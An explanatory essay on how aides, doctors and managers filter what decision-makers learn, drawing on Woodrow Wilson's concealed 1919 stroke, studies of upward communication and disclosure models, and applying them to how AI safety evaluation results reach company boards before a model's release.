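# Who controls what decision-makers learn: unreliable leaders, gatekeepers and AI evaluation results

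## Who controls what decision-makers learn about a leader or a product?

Decision-makers rarely check the facts themselves. They rely on aides, doctors, managers or engineers, who often have an interest in the answer. This reliance is most awkward when the question is whether the person in charge is truthful and well enough to do the job, or when it concerns a product the organisation wants to launch. An AI company can face both problems at once, because the managers who want to release a new model usually also hold its safety test results.

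The United States cabinet faced the first kind of question on Monday 6 October 1919. Four days earlier, President Woodrow Wilson had suffered a stroke that paralysed his left side. Secretary of State Robert Lansing called the ministers together without him, which by custom nobody did. People in Washington knew that Wilson was ill, but hardly anyone knew how ill. The U.S. Supreme Court's *1919 journal* (1919) records that the Chief Justice announced that Monday that the justices would not pay the president their usual visit because of his illness.

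According to the history site HistoryNet, Lansing asked his colleagues who should decide whether the president was disabled. He also asked whether the cabinet should run the executive branch in the meantime. The cabinet members answered neither question and sent for Cary Grayson, Wilson's personal doctor. Grayson told them that the president's mind was "not only clear but very active" and that he had a touch of indigestion and a depleted nervous system. He also objected that Lansing had no authority to call the meeting. After two hours, the Secretary of War asked Grayson to take the cabinet's best wishes to Wilson.

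Lansing had been given a hint. Three days before, when he pressed the president's secretary, Joseph Tumulty, for news, Tumulty had pointed to his own left side. But a private gesture was weak evidence against a doctor's word in front of nine colleagues. Better evidence existed in *Dr. Dercum's Memoranda* (Dercum, 1919), a record of the case by the neurologist Grayson had met at the railway station on the day of the stroke. The memoranda survive among Grayson's papers, and the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library now catalogues them as describing recovery from a stroke. Newspaper readers got the *News Review of Current Events*, which that autumn carried one headline announcing that the cabinet had taken over the rule of the nation and another that read "His ailment not revealed".

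### Principals, gatekeepers and the two flows

Wilson was the principal, the person under whose authority others act. A controlling owner or a chief executive is also a principal. After his stroke, Wilson was an incapacitated principal, one whom illness or injury has left fully or partly unable to do the job. An unreliable principal can do the job, but those who oversee him have reason to doubt his judgement or candour.

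A decision-maker is a person or body with the right to act on the information, such as a cabinet, a board or a release committee. Lansing's first question was about who held this right, because in 1919 the Constitution prescribed no method for removing a disabled president and nobody could say whose decision it was. A gatekeeper decides what information, and which people, reach a decision-maker. Filtering is the gatekeeper's withholding, delaying, summarising, reframing or selecting of information before it reaches the decision-maker. One person can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a chief executive is the decision-maker for his staff and often the gatekeeper for his board.

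These problems get worse in a concentrated organisation, where one person or a small circle controls appointments, information and final decisions. The American government of 1919 was not concentrated in this way, because Congress and the courts did not answer to Wilson. The executive branch came closer, and Lansing lost his job over the meeting four months later.

A gatekeeper can control both what reaches a leader and what everyone else learns about him. Woodrow Wilson's wife, Edith, controlled both. According to *Edith Wilson*, a short biography from the University of Virginia's Miller Center, she screened the papers and visitors that came to the sickroom and hid the severity of his condition from the cabinet and the press.

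A leader can stop hearing about problems even when the leader's own condition is no secret. Richard Rein, the owner of a New Jersey newspaper, had a procedure in January 2002 to clear an artery that was 90 per cent blocked, and his staff knew about it. *On Crippled Leader Syndrome* (Rein, 2003) describes how employees who used to telephone him routinely stopped calling and kept problems from him to avoid adding to his stress. The problems came out anyway, usually at the worst moment. Rein compared himself to the leader in an exercise that a corporate trainer used to run. A team picks a leader to get everyone across a rope bridge, and the trainer then announces that the leader has lost the use of his legs. Almost every time, the leader falls silent while the others argue about how to carry him, even though nothing has happened to his judgement. Rein did not think the change at his paper was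 all bad, since people who had once waited for him began deciding things themselves.

A gatekeeper who controls information both to and from a leader can do more than one who controls only one direction. Outsiders could not check anything with Wilson, and he could not easily find out what they were asking, because his wife withheld even the daily newspapers if she feared they would trouble him. Cabinet members received instructions through her and, as HistoryNet points out, could not tell whether the president had given them.

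### How gatekeepers filter

People can control what decision-makers learn without telling an outright lie. Filtering takes at least six forms, and the Wilson White House used all six in a little over six months.

- Withholding: in mid-October 1919 Edith Wilson vetoed a plan by her husband's doctors to disclose his condition in full, according to President Profiles' *The end of the Wilson administration*.
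- Delay: by her own account she decided "when to present matters to my husband".
- Summary: she condensed the business that she thought important enough for him into what she called "tabloid form".
- Reframing: she told callers that the president had nervous exhaustion, as the historian Rebecca Boggs Roberts recounts in Smithsonian magazine's *How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House*.
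- Restricting access: Grayson (1920), in *Cary T. Grayson Diary*, noted that he had proposed a one-hour limit for the president's first cabinet meeting after the stroke, with his own entrance as the signal to stop.
- Choosing what is measured: when two senators came in December 1919 to judge Wilson's fitness for themselves, his aides had him receive them in bed, in shadow, with a blanket over his left side, for a conversation of about forty minutes.

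Some of this is ordinary staff work. No president can read everything, so somebody has to summarise, and a doctor who allows a convalescent one hour of meetings is doing his job. But it matters a good deal whether the people on the other side know about the filtering. The ministers of April 1920 could see Grayson come in and draw their own conclusions about a man who needed such a limit, while a caller who was told "nervous exhaustion" had no such evidence.

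The senators' visit is the most troubling item on the list because it produced real evidence. It shows that whoever sets a test can get the answer he wants even when the examiner reports honestly. Albert Fall, a Republican who had loudly insisted that Wilson was unfit, saw the president and afterwards told reporters that he seemed "in excellent trim, both mentally and physically". But Fall had only watched Wilson trade remarks for forty minutes, with Fall doing most of the talking. He hadn't seen Wilson concentrate on a long document or run a meeting, which were the abilities in doubt.

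### The captive king

Edith Wilson seems to have acted out of love. She told one of the doctors that she was thinking of her husband and not of the country. The people around other leaders have their own positions to protect. *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (Post and Robins, 1993) describes how an ailing or ageing leader and his close advisers can end up in a "fatal embrace", each dependent on the other for survival. It calls the leader a captive king and the advisers his captive court.

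A leader who is too ill to do the work generally needs people to brief him, carry out his orders and keep up appearances. They exercise power in his name and lose it when he leaves office, so both he and they want to hide the illness. As he gets worse, he needs them more and they have more to answer for if the truth comes out, so both sides have less and less reason to confess.

Algeria may have been an example. President Abdelaziz Bouteflika reportedly had a massive stroke in 2013, won re-election in 2014 and then rarely appeared in public. Analysts at the risk-intelligence firm RANE thought it possible that his inner circle was using him as a prop to keep exercising power (*Taking the Pulse of World Leaders*, 2016). This was conjecture, but outsiders probably could not have had better evidence while he was in office. An older example, from the eighteenth century, is easier to document.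 *Mental incapacity in high office* (Smith, Bhugra and colleagues, 2025) briefly recounts how, as the mental illness of Christian VII of Denmark and Norway worsened, his physician, Johann Friedrich Struensee, became a trusted adviser and then de facto regent, and was eventually executed.

Post and Robins confine the idea to closed societies with no clear mechanism of succession. The United States under Wilson fits only partly, because it held elections on schedule. But the country had no rule for dealing with a disabled president until the Twenty-fifth Amendment of 1967, and that gap may have mattered more than the elections did. According to Smith and colleagues, many democracies' legal provisions on mental incapacity are still poorly defined, untested or missing, though they expect concealment to be more likely under autocrats.

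According to an article from the Hoover Institution, by contrast, a leader's backers stay loyal only as long as they expect him to keep delivering money and power, and they start looking for his successor once they learn that he is dying. On that view, the leader should hide his illness above all from his own circle. According to *A dangerous virus in the body politic*, The Independent's review of the book by Post and Robins, President Georges Pompidou of France kept his bone-marrow cancer secret for well over a year, and the Shah of Iran concealed his leukaemia for even longer.

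The two accounts are probably about different people. A general or minister with his own following can bargain with the next leader, but a wife, private doctor or personal secretary mostly cannot, because the position is worth nothing under anyone else. If so, the most stubborn gatekeepers will be those whose standing depends entirely on their personal tie to the leader, as happened with Wilson. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and gatekeepers may shield a leader even when they have nothing to gain. Ira Chaleff, who writes about how people serve leaders, argued in The Fulcrum's *Illness, Presidents, and Confidantes* that the norm of protecting a political boss is so strong that appeals to the national interest do not change how staff behave.

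Even leaders in perfect health can cut off their own supply of information if they are insecure. *Selfobjects* (Post, 2014) contrasts secure leaders, who want advisers to challenge them, with insecure ones, who are hurt by criticism and whose subordinates soon learn to be careful about what they say.

### Evaluations and release decisions at AI companies

Developers train an AI model on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that bears on whether it is safe to release. Testers might give the model a practice computer network to see whether it can break in, or put it in a situation where it could gain by cheating to see whether it does. The raw results are the transcripts, logs and scores from these tests, before anyone has selected or summarised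 them.

The release decision is whether to make the model available outside the company. Several large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which evaluation results require which safeguards, and who decides. When the company releases the model, it usually also publishes a system card, which describes the model, the tests and the findings. The company writes the card itself, so even when its staff have worked carefully, readers get a summary from an interested party.

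Suppose a company's board must approve a release, a power not every board has. The testing team reports to a manager, the manager to an executive and the executive to the chief executive, and the board may see only a short presentation. Every form of filtering the Wilson household used is possible along the way. An executive can leave out a bad run, send the full report the night before the vote, reduce hundreds of transcripts to one reassuring line, call a failure a known limitation, or keep the lead tester out of the boardroom. The easiest method may be to choose what is measured. Testers who give a model one attempt at a hard task, without useful tools, will tend to get a lower score than testers who give it a hundred attempts and good tools, and the low score will be as genuine as Fall's impression of the president.

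Other people controlled access to Wilson, whereas a chief executive often controls what the board learns about him. Directors who doubt his candour may have to get their evidence from him or from people whose careers he controls. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board gave a lack of candour as its reason for dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman.

The example of the captive king applies only loosely to companies. A company normally has a body with the formal power to replace its chief executive, which closed societies lack. But if a founder controls the votes, that power may have little practical effect. Executives whose jobs and shares depend on the founder and on a successful launch are then in a position similar to that of the king's court.

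In one way, a board has a harder task than Wilson's cabinet did. The cabinet could see signs of Wilson's illness when they finally met him in April 1920, and the Treasury Secretary was shocked at how old and worn he looked. But a director can chat with a model for a week and see no sign of a dangerous ability that only expert testing reveals.

In another way the task is easier than it was for Wilson's cabinet, because evaluations leave records and can be repeated. A company can hand over transcripts and let someone else run the same test on the same model. This helps only if that person has access and can report the findings to the decision-maker. One arrangement is an independent reporting line, which reaches the decision-maker without passing through the people whose work is being judged. Another is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the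 same access as its staff. Lansing had neither, and the only doctor who came to the cabinet room was the president's own.

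## How does information change on its way to the top?

Edith Wilson and Cary Grayson stood directly between the president and everyone else, so Lansing at least knew whom to doubt. In a large organisation, a warning usually has to go through several people, and it can be lost without any of them lying. Some information is lost at each layer of management, as people report their conclusions without the evidence. Someone with an interest in the answer may also withhold bad results or choose tests that the product is likely to pass.

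### Loss by layer

Suppose an engineer finds a fault that ought to stop a launch, and her warning must pass through five managers, one above another, to reach the person who decides. If each manager independently passes on a serious warning with probability 0.8, the chance that it arrives is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If that probability were 0.95, the chance would still be only about 0.77.

Silence at the top is therefore weak evidence that all is well. Suppose one launch in ten has a serious fault, the engineer always spots it and nobody raises false alarms. If a warning must go through five managers, each with a 0.8 chance of passing it on, an executive who hears nothing can lower their estimate of the chance of a fault only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

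In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson based a theory of firm size on the way losses multiply from one layer to the next. Each extra layer adds another retelling between the facts and the top executive. Instructions deteriorate in the same way going down, so at some point a firm loses more by growing than it gains. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) revisits Williamson's argument and gives an example. If 90 per cent of an instruction survives the first step down and 95 per cent of that survives the next, the worker receives 85.5 per cent of what the boss intended.

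Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or redraw a picture, each working from the previous person's version. After eighteen redrawings, an owl had become a recognisable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. Participants were often satisfied that they had left out only inessential details.

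Unlike Bartlett's subjects, who had no stake in whether the picture was an owl, managers usually have a stake in what they report. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs argued that this biases their errors in one direction. Officials distort what they relay upwards, and the distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. People at the top may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Another economist, Kenneth Boulding, said in a 1966 lecture that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation was, the more likely its leaders were to operate in "purely imaginary worlds". That would be a problem for concentrated organisations, but Boulding had not measured anything.

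The 0.33 rests on assumptions that may not hold. Two of Williamson's critics, Marris and Mueller, argued that good monitoring could stop errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than the original. Their reply works for the owl, but it seems too strong for an office, where a puzzled manager can telephone the engineer. It is also doubtful that the managers decide independently. If all five pass on the same alarming warnings and hold back the same borderline ones, the chance that a warning arrives rises, in the extreme case to 0.8. The chance falls if each manager softens the wording, because the fourth then sees a milder warning than the first did. Measurements are scarce. As late as 2015, Reitzig and Maciejovsky wrote in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that little was known about how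 hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upward.

Counting the layers a warning must climb can be badly misleading, because messages skip layers and a warning that reaches the top can still achieve nothing. When a spying scandal broke over the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, the top four ranks of the American department responsible for it contained 18 layers and 143 senior executives, up from 10 layers and 56 executives when the department was founded, according to Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy*. If a warning had an 80 per cent chance of getting through each layer, it would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of getting through all 18. Yet the laboratory's weaknesses were widely known in Washington. According to Brookings, the problem was finding anyone to hold responsible.

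Cutting layers also has a drawback, because each manager then has more subordinates and less time to listen to each one. A hundred workers need four levels if each manager has five subordinates, but three if each has ten. The net effect could go either way. Downs recommended duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle levels, which look wasteful but let leaders check how much the official route distorts information. Sending the engineer's warning up two independent chains of five managers, instead of one, raises the chance that it arrives from 33 to 55 per cent.

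### Conclusions without the evidence

Detail can also disappear even when every message arrives. Suppose a tester runs forty trials of an AI model and it does something dangerous in three of them. She suspects that a broken tool caused two of the failures, so she writes that the model is probably safe, subject to a rerun. Her manager reports that testing found no significant problems. An executive then puts a green square on a slide for the board. Each version is a tolerable summary of the one before, but a director who sees the green square doesn't know to ask about the tool.

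In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and sends up only the conclusion. The recipient can do little to check the conclusion and has to judge it by how much they trust the sender. This gives considerable influence to whoever is closest to the facts, whether or not that person wants it.

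A report may rest on five findings, each 85 per cent likely to be right. If the findings are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 44 per cent. A manager who writes up each one as settled makes the report look certain when it is more likely than not that at least one finding is wrong, and he probably doesn't feel that he has misled anyone.

Downs's own paper is an example of information lost through condensing. The American Economic Association gave him 3,300 words for a theory that filled a manuscript of about 180,000, later published as *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967). He spent 1,800 words on his assumptions and used the rest to list hypotheses without explaining them. A reader of the short version learns that distortions accumulate but not why Downs thought so. Downs did tell his readers that he had cut the explanations, whereas a green square doesn't show that anything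 was left out.

Some experts leave out their uncertainty before their findings reach a manager. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes experts who dislike stating how unsure they are because they feel a figure would suggest more precision than they have. Their reluctance is understandable, but decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is. They are the least qualified people in the chain to judge this, and they may guess wrong.

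### Withheld results

None of the changes described so far required a motive. Suppose now that an executive wants the board to think a test score is high. He knows the score, which is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. He can hide it but can't forge it. The board knows that the test took place.

On these assumptions, an executive can hide almost nothing. If all executives kept quiet, the board would assume the average score, 0.5. Anyone with a higher score would then do better by showing it. That would leave only those below 0.5 silent, and their average is 0.25, so an executive with a 0.4 would now do better by speaking up too. The reasoning repeats until a score of zero is the only one left to hide. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News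 and Bad News*, both published in 1981, present versions of the argument.

Most theories at the time concluded that full disclosure was best whenever managers could make credible announcements, as Dye (1986) noted in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*. This influential result didn't match practice, because real managers often keep quiet. A company might hide a formula from its competitors, but that doesn't explain why it would hide an earnings forecast that would move the share price without changing future earnings. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) proposed that managers can withhold such a forecast because investors can't be sure they have one. Some silent managers really have nothing to report, so investors can't tell which ones are withholding a forecast.

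The size of the hiding place is easy to work out for the executive's test score. Let p be the probability that a result exists, and let t be the score below which he keeps quiet. The board can hear nothing for two reasons. Either there is no result, with probability 1 − p, in which case its best guess is 0.5, or there is a result below t, with probability pt, in which case its best guess is t/2. At the threshold, the executive must be indifferent between showing t and staying silent, so t has to equal the board's average guess on hearing nothing:

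t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Solving for t gives t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p. For three values of p, the table shows t, how often the board hears nothing, and how often a result was withheld in those cases.

| Probability that a result exists (p) | Scores withheld | Board hears nothing | Silence conceals a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 71% of the time | 29% of the time |
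| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 32% of the time | 68% of the time |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 10% of the time | 90% of the time |

As p approaches 1, t approaches 0 and the executive again hides nothing. A board that has no idea whether anyone ran a test is therefore in the worst position. It usually hears nothing and has no good reason to be suspicious, because 71 per cent of those silences are innocent. Dye reached a related result for share prices in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*. The more likely investors are to know whether the firm has received information, the lower the threshold below which it withholds. These results are the theoretical case for requiring people to register tests before they run them.

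Unravelling can also fail because disclosure is costly. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models managers who, facing such a cost, disclose only sufficiently good news even when everyone knows that they are informed. All these models assume that the receiver is exactly as suspicious of silence as they should be. A director with eleven other items on the agenda may not notice that a result is missing, and then the executive can hide more than the table suggests.

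A board can order the executive to hand over the score, which investors mostly cannot do, but it has to know what to ask for.

### Choosing the tests

An executive who has to report a test result can still run several tests and choose which result to report. Suppose an AI model has a dangerous ability that appears in half of all possible test set-ups, depending on the wording of the task, the tools and the time allowed. If the executive tries five set-ups chosen at random, the chance that at least one won't reveal the ability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent.

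How much a clean result should reassure a board depends on how many tests were run and how the testers chose which results to report. Suppose the board initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose also that a safe model always produces clean results, while a dangerous one does so half the time, independently in each set-up. If the testers named a single set-up in advance and it came back clean, the chance of danger falls to 33 per cent. If they ran five and all came back clean, it falls to 3 per cent. But if they ran five and showed the board only the best result, it falls only to 49 per cent. The board could receive the same report in the first and third cases.

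A danger that appears in most set-ups is harder to avoid finding, but a tester can keep trying new set-ups until one gives a clean result. If the danger appears in nine set-ups out of ten, five attempts have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one clean result, and twenty-two attempts have about a 90 per cent chance. Twenty-two crash tests would be expensive, but running an automated test on an AI model twenty-two times may cost very little, so cost is less of a safeguard here than it is for cars. Drug makers that published their favourable trials and withheld the others relied on similar arithmetic.

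Experienced testers may not need any failed attempts to get a favorable result. Someone who knows where a system is weak can choose a set-up that avoids the weakness, run it once and report everything. Wilson's aides did roughly this with the two senators. An auditor who later asked for suppressed results would find none, so the choice of tests is harder to police than the withholding of results.

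The remedy probably has to start with who commissions the tests. Stockfisch, writing for RAND about American defence management, argued that information would not improve until people recognised how its quality depended on the incentives to produce it. He suggested this might mean shifting decision-making authority as well as asking for better studies.

### Formal and real authority

Someone with the right to make a decision has little control over it if she doesn't know what the choices are. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a superior and a subordinate are looking for the best of several projects, and each either learns what all the projects are worth or learns nothing. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes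 best. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse.

Suppose the superior is informed 20 per cent of the time and the subordinate 90 per cent. She then makes the choice in 20 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), only he is informed and she approves what he proposes. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither is informed and they do nothing. She has formal authority in every case. How much she loses under this arrangement depends on how well their interests match. If they would prefer the same project 60 per cent of the time, she gets the project she prefers in about 63 per cent of all cases.

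Subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent or when they report to several superiors at once. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it arrives, when they usually have to approve it. They also note that shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

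Subordinates can also keep the superior ignorant on purpose. In one version of the model, the subordinate knows something that would make it easier for his superior to investigate, such as which projects deserve a look. Telling her helps him if he would otherwise have found nothing, since she may then pick a project that also benefits him. It hurts him if he would have found his own favourite and got her to approve it. He therefore keeps quiet if his chance of being informed is greater than the share of his best possible benefit that he would get from her favourite project. For example, he keeps quiet if he is informed 90 per cent of the time and her favourite would give him only 30 per cent of that benefit.

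A subordinate whom the leader couldn't overrule would have no such reason to stay silent, because what she learned could only help him. A leader who insists on deciding everything may therefore hear less than one who delegates, at least when her interests differ sharply from her subordinate's. The effect can reverse when their interests are close and passing on information takes effort. This is a theoretical result about two people, and a founder deals with more than one subordinate, but it gives a reason to expect filtering in organisations where power is concentrated, even when the leader is healthy and wants the truth.

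Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one of the projects would do the superior real harm, she can protect herself by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that project out. A board could likewise refuse to approve a release until it sees proof that the release is safe. But this works only with what economists call hard information, which the recipient can verify. Once three managers have reduced forty transcripts to a green square, the information is soft, and a board that demands proof will get another summary it can't verify.

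### Why people keep bad news to themselves

These models assume people who calculate. The experiments and interviews suggest that something less deliberate is often going on.

The best-known demonstration that people hold back bad news is Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser's *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Students who came for an experiment learned that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should phone home at once. Some heard that very good news was waiting for him, and others that the news was very bad. Students with good news tended to tell him so, while those with bad news more often told him only to call home. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. The students had not caused the news and faced no penalty for delivering it. People seem to dislike passing on bad news even when doing so won't harm them,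 so fear for their careers would add to a reluctance they already have.

William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962) studied 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors at three large companies, and measured how closely each pair agreed about the problems the junior manager faced in his job. The more the junior manager wanted promotion, the less the two agreed. The pattern was stronger where he distrusted his boss, though trust did not remove it. Read could not show that anyone had hidden anything, because an ambitious manager might see his job differently from his boss. Still, promotion depends on the boss's opinion, which gives a manager a reason to keep his difficulties to himself.

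For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent said that at least once they had felt unable to raise something important with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Many also worried about damaging relationships, or thought that speaking up would change nothing. The study shows that the experience is common, but the sample was small and a single occasion was enough to count, so the 85 per cent can't replace the 0.2 chance of losing a warning at each layer.

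The most detailed company case is Nokia, which led the world in mobile phones when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy's *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016) draws on 76 interviews with Nokia managers, engineers and outside experts about the years from 2005 to 2010. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders and pressed their subordinates for fast results. Middle managers feared the top managers, so they kept quiet about delays and problems with Nokia's phone software or gave optimistic accounts of it. The top managers, many of whom lacked the technical background to see through this, continued to overestimate what the company could deliver.

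Both groups had reasons to be afraid, and each made the other's position worse. But the interviewees were explaining a famous defeat after it had happened, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that everyone was too frightened to speak up than to admit having misjudged the situation. Nokia's software was also hard to fix, so better reporting might have shown its leaders the problem more clearly without helping them solve it. The interviews are strong evidence that fear distorted the reports, but weaker evidence that it lost Nokia the market.

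A warning doesn't always weaken when it passes through another person. Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed more than two million reports that employees of listed American companies had made through internal channels. Managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports, where the reporter had only heard about the problem from someone else, than on firsthand ones. But the data cover only concerns that somebody filed, so they miss the kind that Milliken's interviewees had kept to themselves. The greatest loss may come before the first manager hears anything, in which case removing layers of management would do little about it.

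### The case for filtering

An official can usefully hear from fewer people as their messages get longer, a point that Nautilus Institute's *Gatekeepers, Intermediaries, and the Attention Deficit* takes from Downs. A director with two hours to spare can read 40 three-minute summaries or one two-hour report. Most managers have little spare time. Fulk and Mani cite an estimate that managers already spend between a third and two-thirds of their time communicating with subordinates.

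Suppose 100 warnings come in and five of them are serious. An executive who has time to read ten and chooses them at random has a 10 per cent chance of seeing any particular serious one. An assistant who recognises serious warnings 80 per cent of the time, and passes on only ten, raises that chance to 80 per cent. Even the chain of five managers, at 33 per cent, does better than choosing at random, provided that it also filters out most of the trivial warnings. A leader who reacts to a missed warning by having everything sent straight to her could easily miss more.

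Leaving subordinates alone also has benefits. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works harder to find good projects when he expects his superior to interfere less, because his effort is then more likely to affect the outcome. A superior who investigates everything therefore gains control at the expense of the subordinates' initiative. They argue that, in a sense, the best-designed organisations always have overloaded bosses.

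They make an exception for cases where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. In those cases, more checking improves behaviour. Safety testing involves both kinds of work. Finding an unforeseen danger takes initiative, and a board that second-guesses every experiment may get less imaginative ones. But everyone knows in advance that discarding a failed run is wrong, so a board can check for that as often as it likes without discouraging good staff.

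## What happened when the people around an ill leader controlled news of his condition?

News of a leader's health often reaches outsiders through only one or two people who see him every day, typically a spouse and a doctor. With so few people passing it on, little gets lost by accident, so what outsiders learn depends mostly on what those people choose to tell them.

### What Wilson's doctors knew and what they published

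Woodrow Wilson's doctors kept notes, so we can compare what they knew with what they announced. By 4:30 p.m. on 2 October 1919, the day of the stroke, the neurologist Dercum had found the president's left arm and leg completely paralysed. Grayson (1919), in *Woodrow Wilson Stroke*, drafted a statement attributing the paralysis to a clot in the brain. The doctors had immediately informed Edith Wilson and the president's daughter Margaret.

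The public heard that day that the president was "a very sick man" who needed absolute rest, according to The Conversation. On 11 October Dercum examined him again, and he couldn't move the paralysed limbs when asked. Five days later Grayson and two colleagues issued a bulletin, printed in The Brooklyn Daily Eagle's *President Rests Well; Distress Relieved* (1919), saying that a two-day discomfort had eased, the president had slept well, and his temperature, pulse, breathing and kidney function were normal. All of this was probably true, but readers couldn't have learned from it that he was paralysed.

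Grayson would neither confirm nor deny rumours of damage to Wilson's brain, which *President Wilson's Illness* (1919) reported in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion on 14 October. He did tell a friend that the president's mind was as good as ever, in a letter that the New York World published and Dominion (1919) reported on 17 October. In December an American politician told the Daily Mail that Wilson's physicians were insisting there had been no stroke, according to the Southland Times' *President Wilson* (1919). If so, they had gone from withholding information to lying, but the politician was anonymous and may have been repeating gossip.

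The draft also shows why Grayson never issued it. At first he hoped the paralysis would pass. After Dercum's second examination, on 4 October, made that unlikely, all the consultants wanted to tell the public everything. Grayson wrote that they put this off because of someone's wishes, but he left the name blank. Further down he wrote that Edith Wilson was "absolutely opposed". He also wrote that he had thought general statements wise because the patient was improving, which is the only reason Dercum recorded. Grayson later blamed Edith, but his own notes suggest that they shared the responsibility.

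His claim about the president's mind had some basis. On 18 October Dercum found that Wilson answered questions "readily, cheerfully and accurately", and the president made a pun about his "abominable" muscles. But a bedside examination couldn't show whether Wilson could weigh the merits of a treaty. When Treasury Secretary David Houston finally saw Wilson at a cabinet meeting in April 1920, he thought the president had trouble keeping his mind on the discussion.

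### Who got into the sickroom

Edith Wilson said the idea of screening what reached her husband came from Dercum. In her account, quoted in WETA's *The First Female President Was Never Elected and Didn't Want the Job*, he told her to have everything come to her and to settle what she could with the heads of departments without involving her husband, because each new worry would be like a knife in an open wound. She published this account nearly twenty years later, when Dercum was dead and couldn't dispute it.

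Officials sent their memoranda to Grayson, who passed them to Edith, and nobody knew whether an answer would follow. Some papers came back with notes in her handwriting. She turned away Vice President Thomas Marshall when he came to visit. Before Houston moved to the Treasury, she interviewed him and told him he had the job. HistoryNet counts 28 bills that became law without the president's signature. His secretary, Joseph Tumulty, prepared the annual message to Congress that December, and the Speaker of the House remarked that he could find no trace of the president in it.

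Tumulty gave a different account in his memoir, *Woodrow Wilson as I Know Him*, where he insisted that Wilson was never out of touch with business for a whole week and followed the miners' strike daily. Tumulty had helped run the sickroom, so he had a reason to write this. His memory is also doubtful. He described the president's whole left side as paralysed on the train in September, but Grayson had told Dercum only of a slight facial droop that soon went away.

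Senators Albert Fall and Gilbert Hitchcock visited Wilson on 5 December, the nearest anyone came to an outside examination. They officially came to discuss Mexico, where kidnappers had seized an American consular agent. Tumulty agreed to see the senators that same afternoon and called in the Democratic Party's head of publicity to help rehearse. According to Smithsonian magazine, Wilson's team left a Senate report on Mexico within reach of his good right hand, and he waved it when Fall asked whether he had seen it. Grayson placed the chairs so that the visitors could see little of the president's left side. He then came in and announced that the kidnappers had released their prisoner, which left Fall with nothing to discuss.

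More than a hundred reporters were waiting downstairs. Edith later wrote that Fall told them Wilson had the use of both sides of his body, which even she called an overstatement. The Conversation gives a less flattering version, in which the senators called his mind "clear as a bell" but admitted that he was in bad physical shape. Wilson's best-known joke from that day is also doubtful. When Fall said that everyone had been praying for him, Wilson supposedly asked, "Which way, Senator?" But PBS's *Woodrow Wilson stroke* notes that neither Edith nor Grayson recorded the joke in the memoranda they wrote that day.

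Before calling the cabinet together, Secretary of State Robert Lansing approached the president's staff. According to Tumulty, Lansing suggested soon after the stroke that either Tumulty or Grayson certify that the president was disabled. Both refused, and Tumulty added that they would jointly repudiate anyone outside the White House who tried to do so. Wilson later forced Lansing out, though probably not only because of the cabinet meeting. He had already talked of demanding Lansing's resignation in September, on learning that Lansing had criticised the League of Nations in private. But Wilson's letter to Lansing cited the meeting, so anyone thinking of raising the question of the president's disability again could see that they might lose their job.

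### Did the concealment cost the treaty?

The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the war with Germany and created the League of Nations, needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Under Article 10, League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Republicans, would accept the treaty only with reservations, above all that the United States would have no obligation under Article 10 unless Congress agreed. On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with and without reservations. Democrats, on Wilson's instructions, helped defeat the version with reservations, and the version without them lost by 53 votes to 38. On 19 March 1920 a majority voted for the treaty with reservations, 49 to 35, but this was seven votes short of two-thirds.

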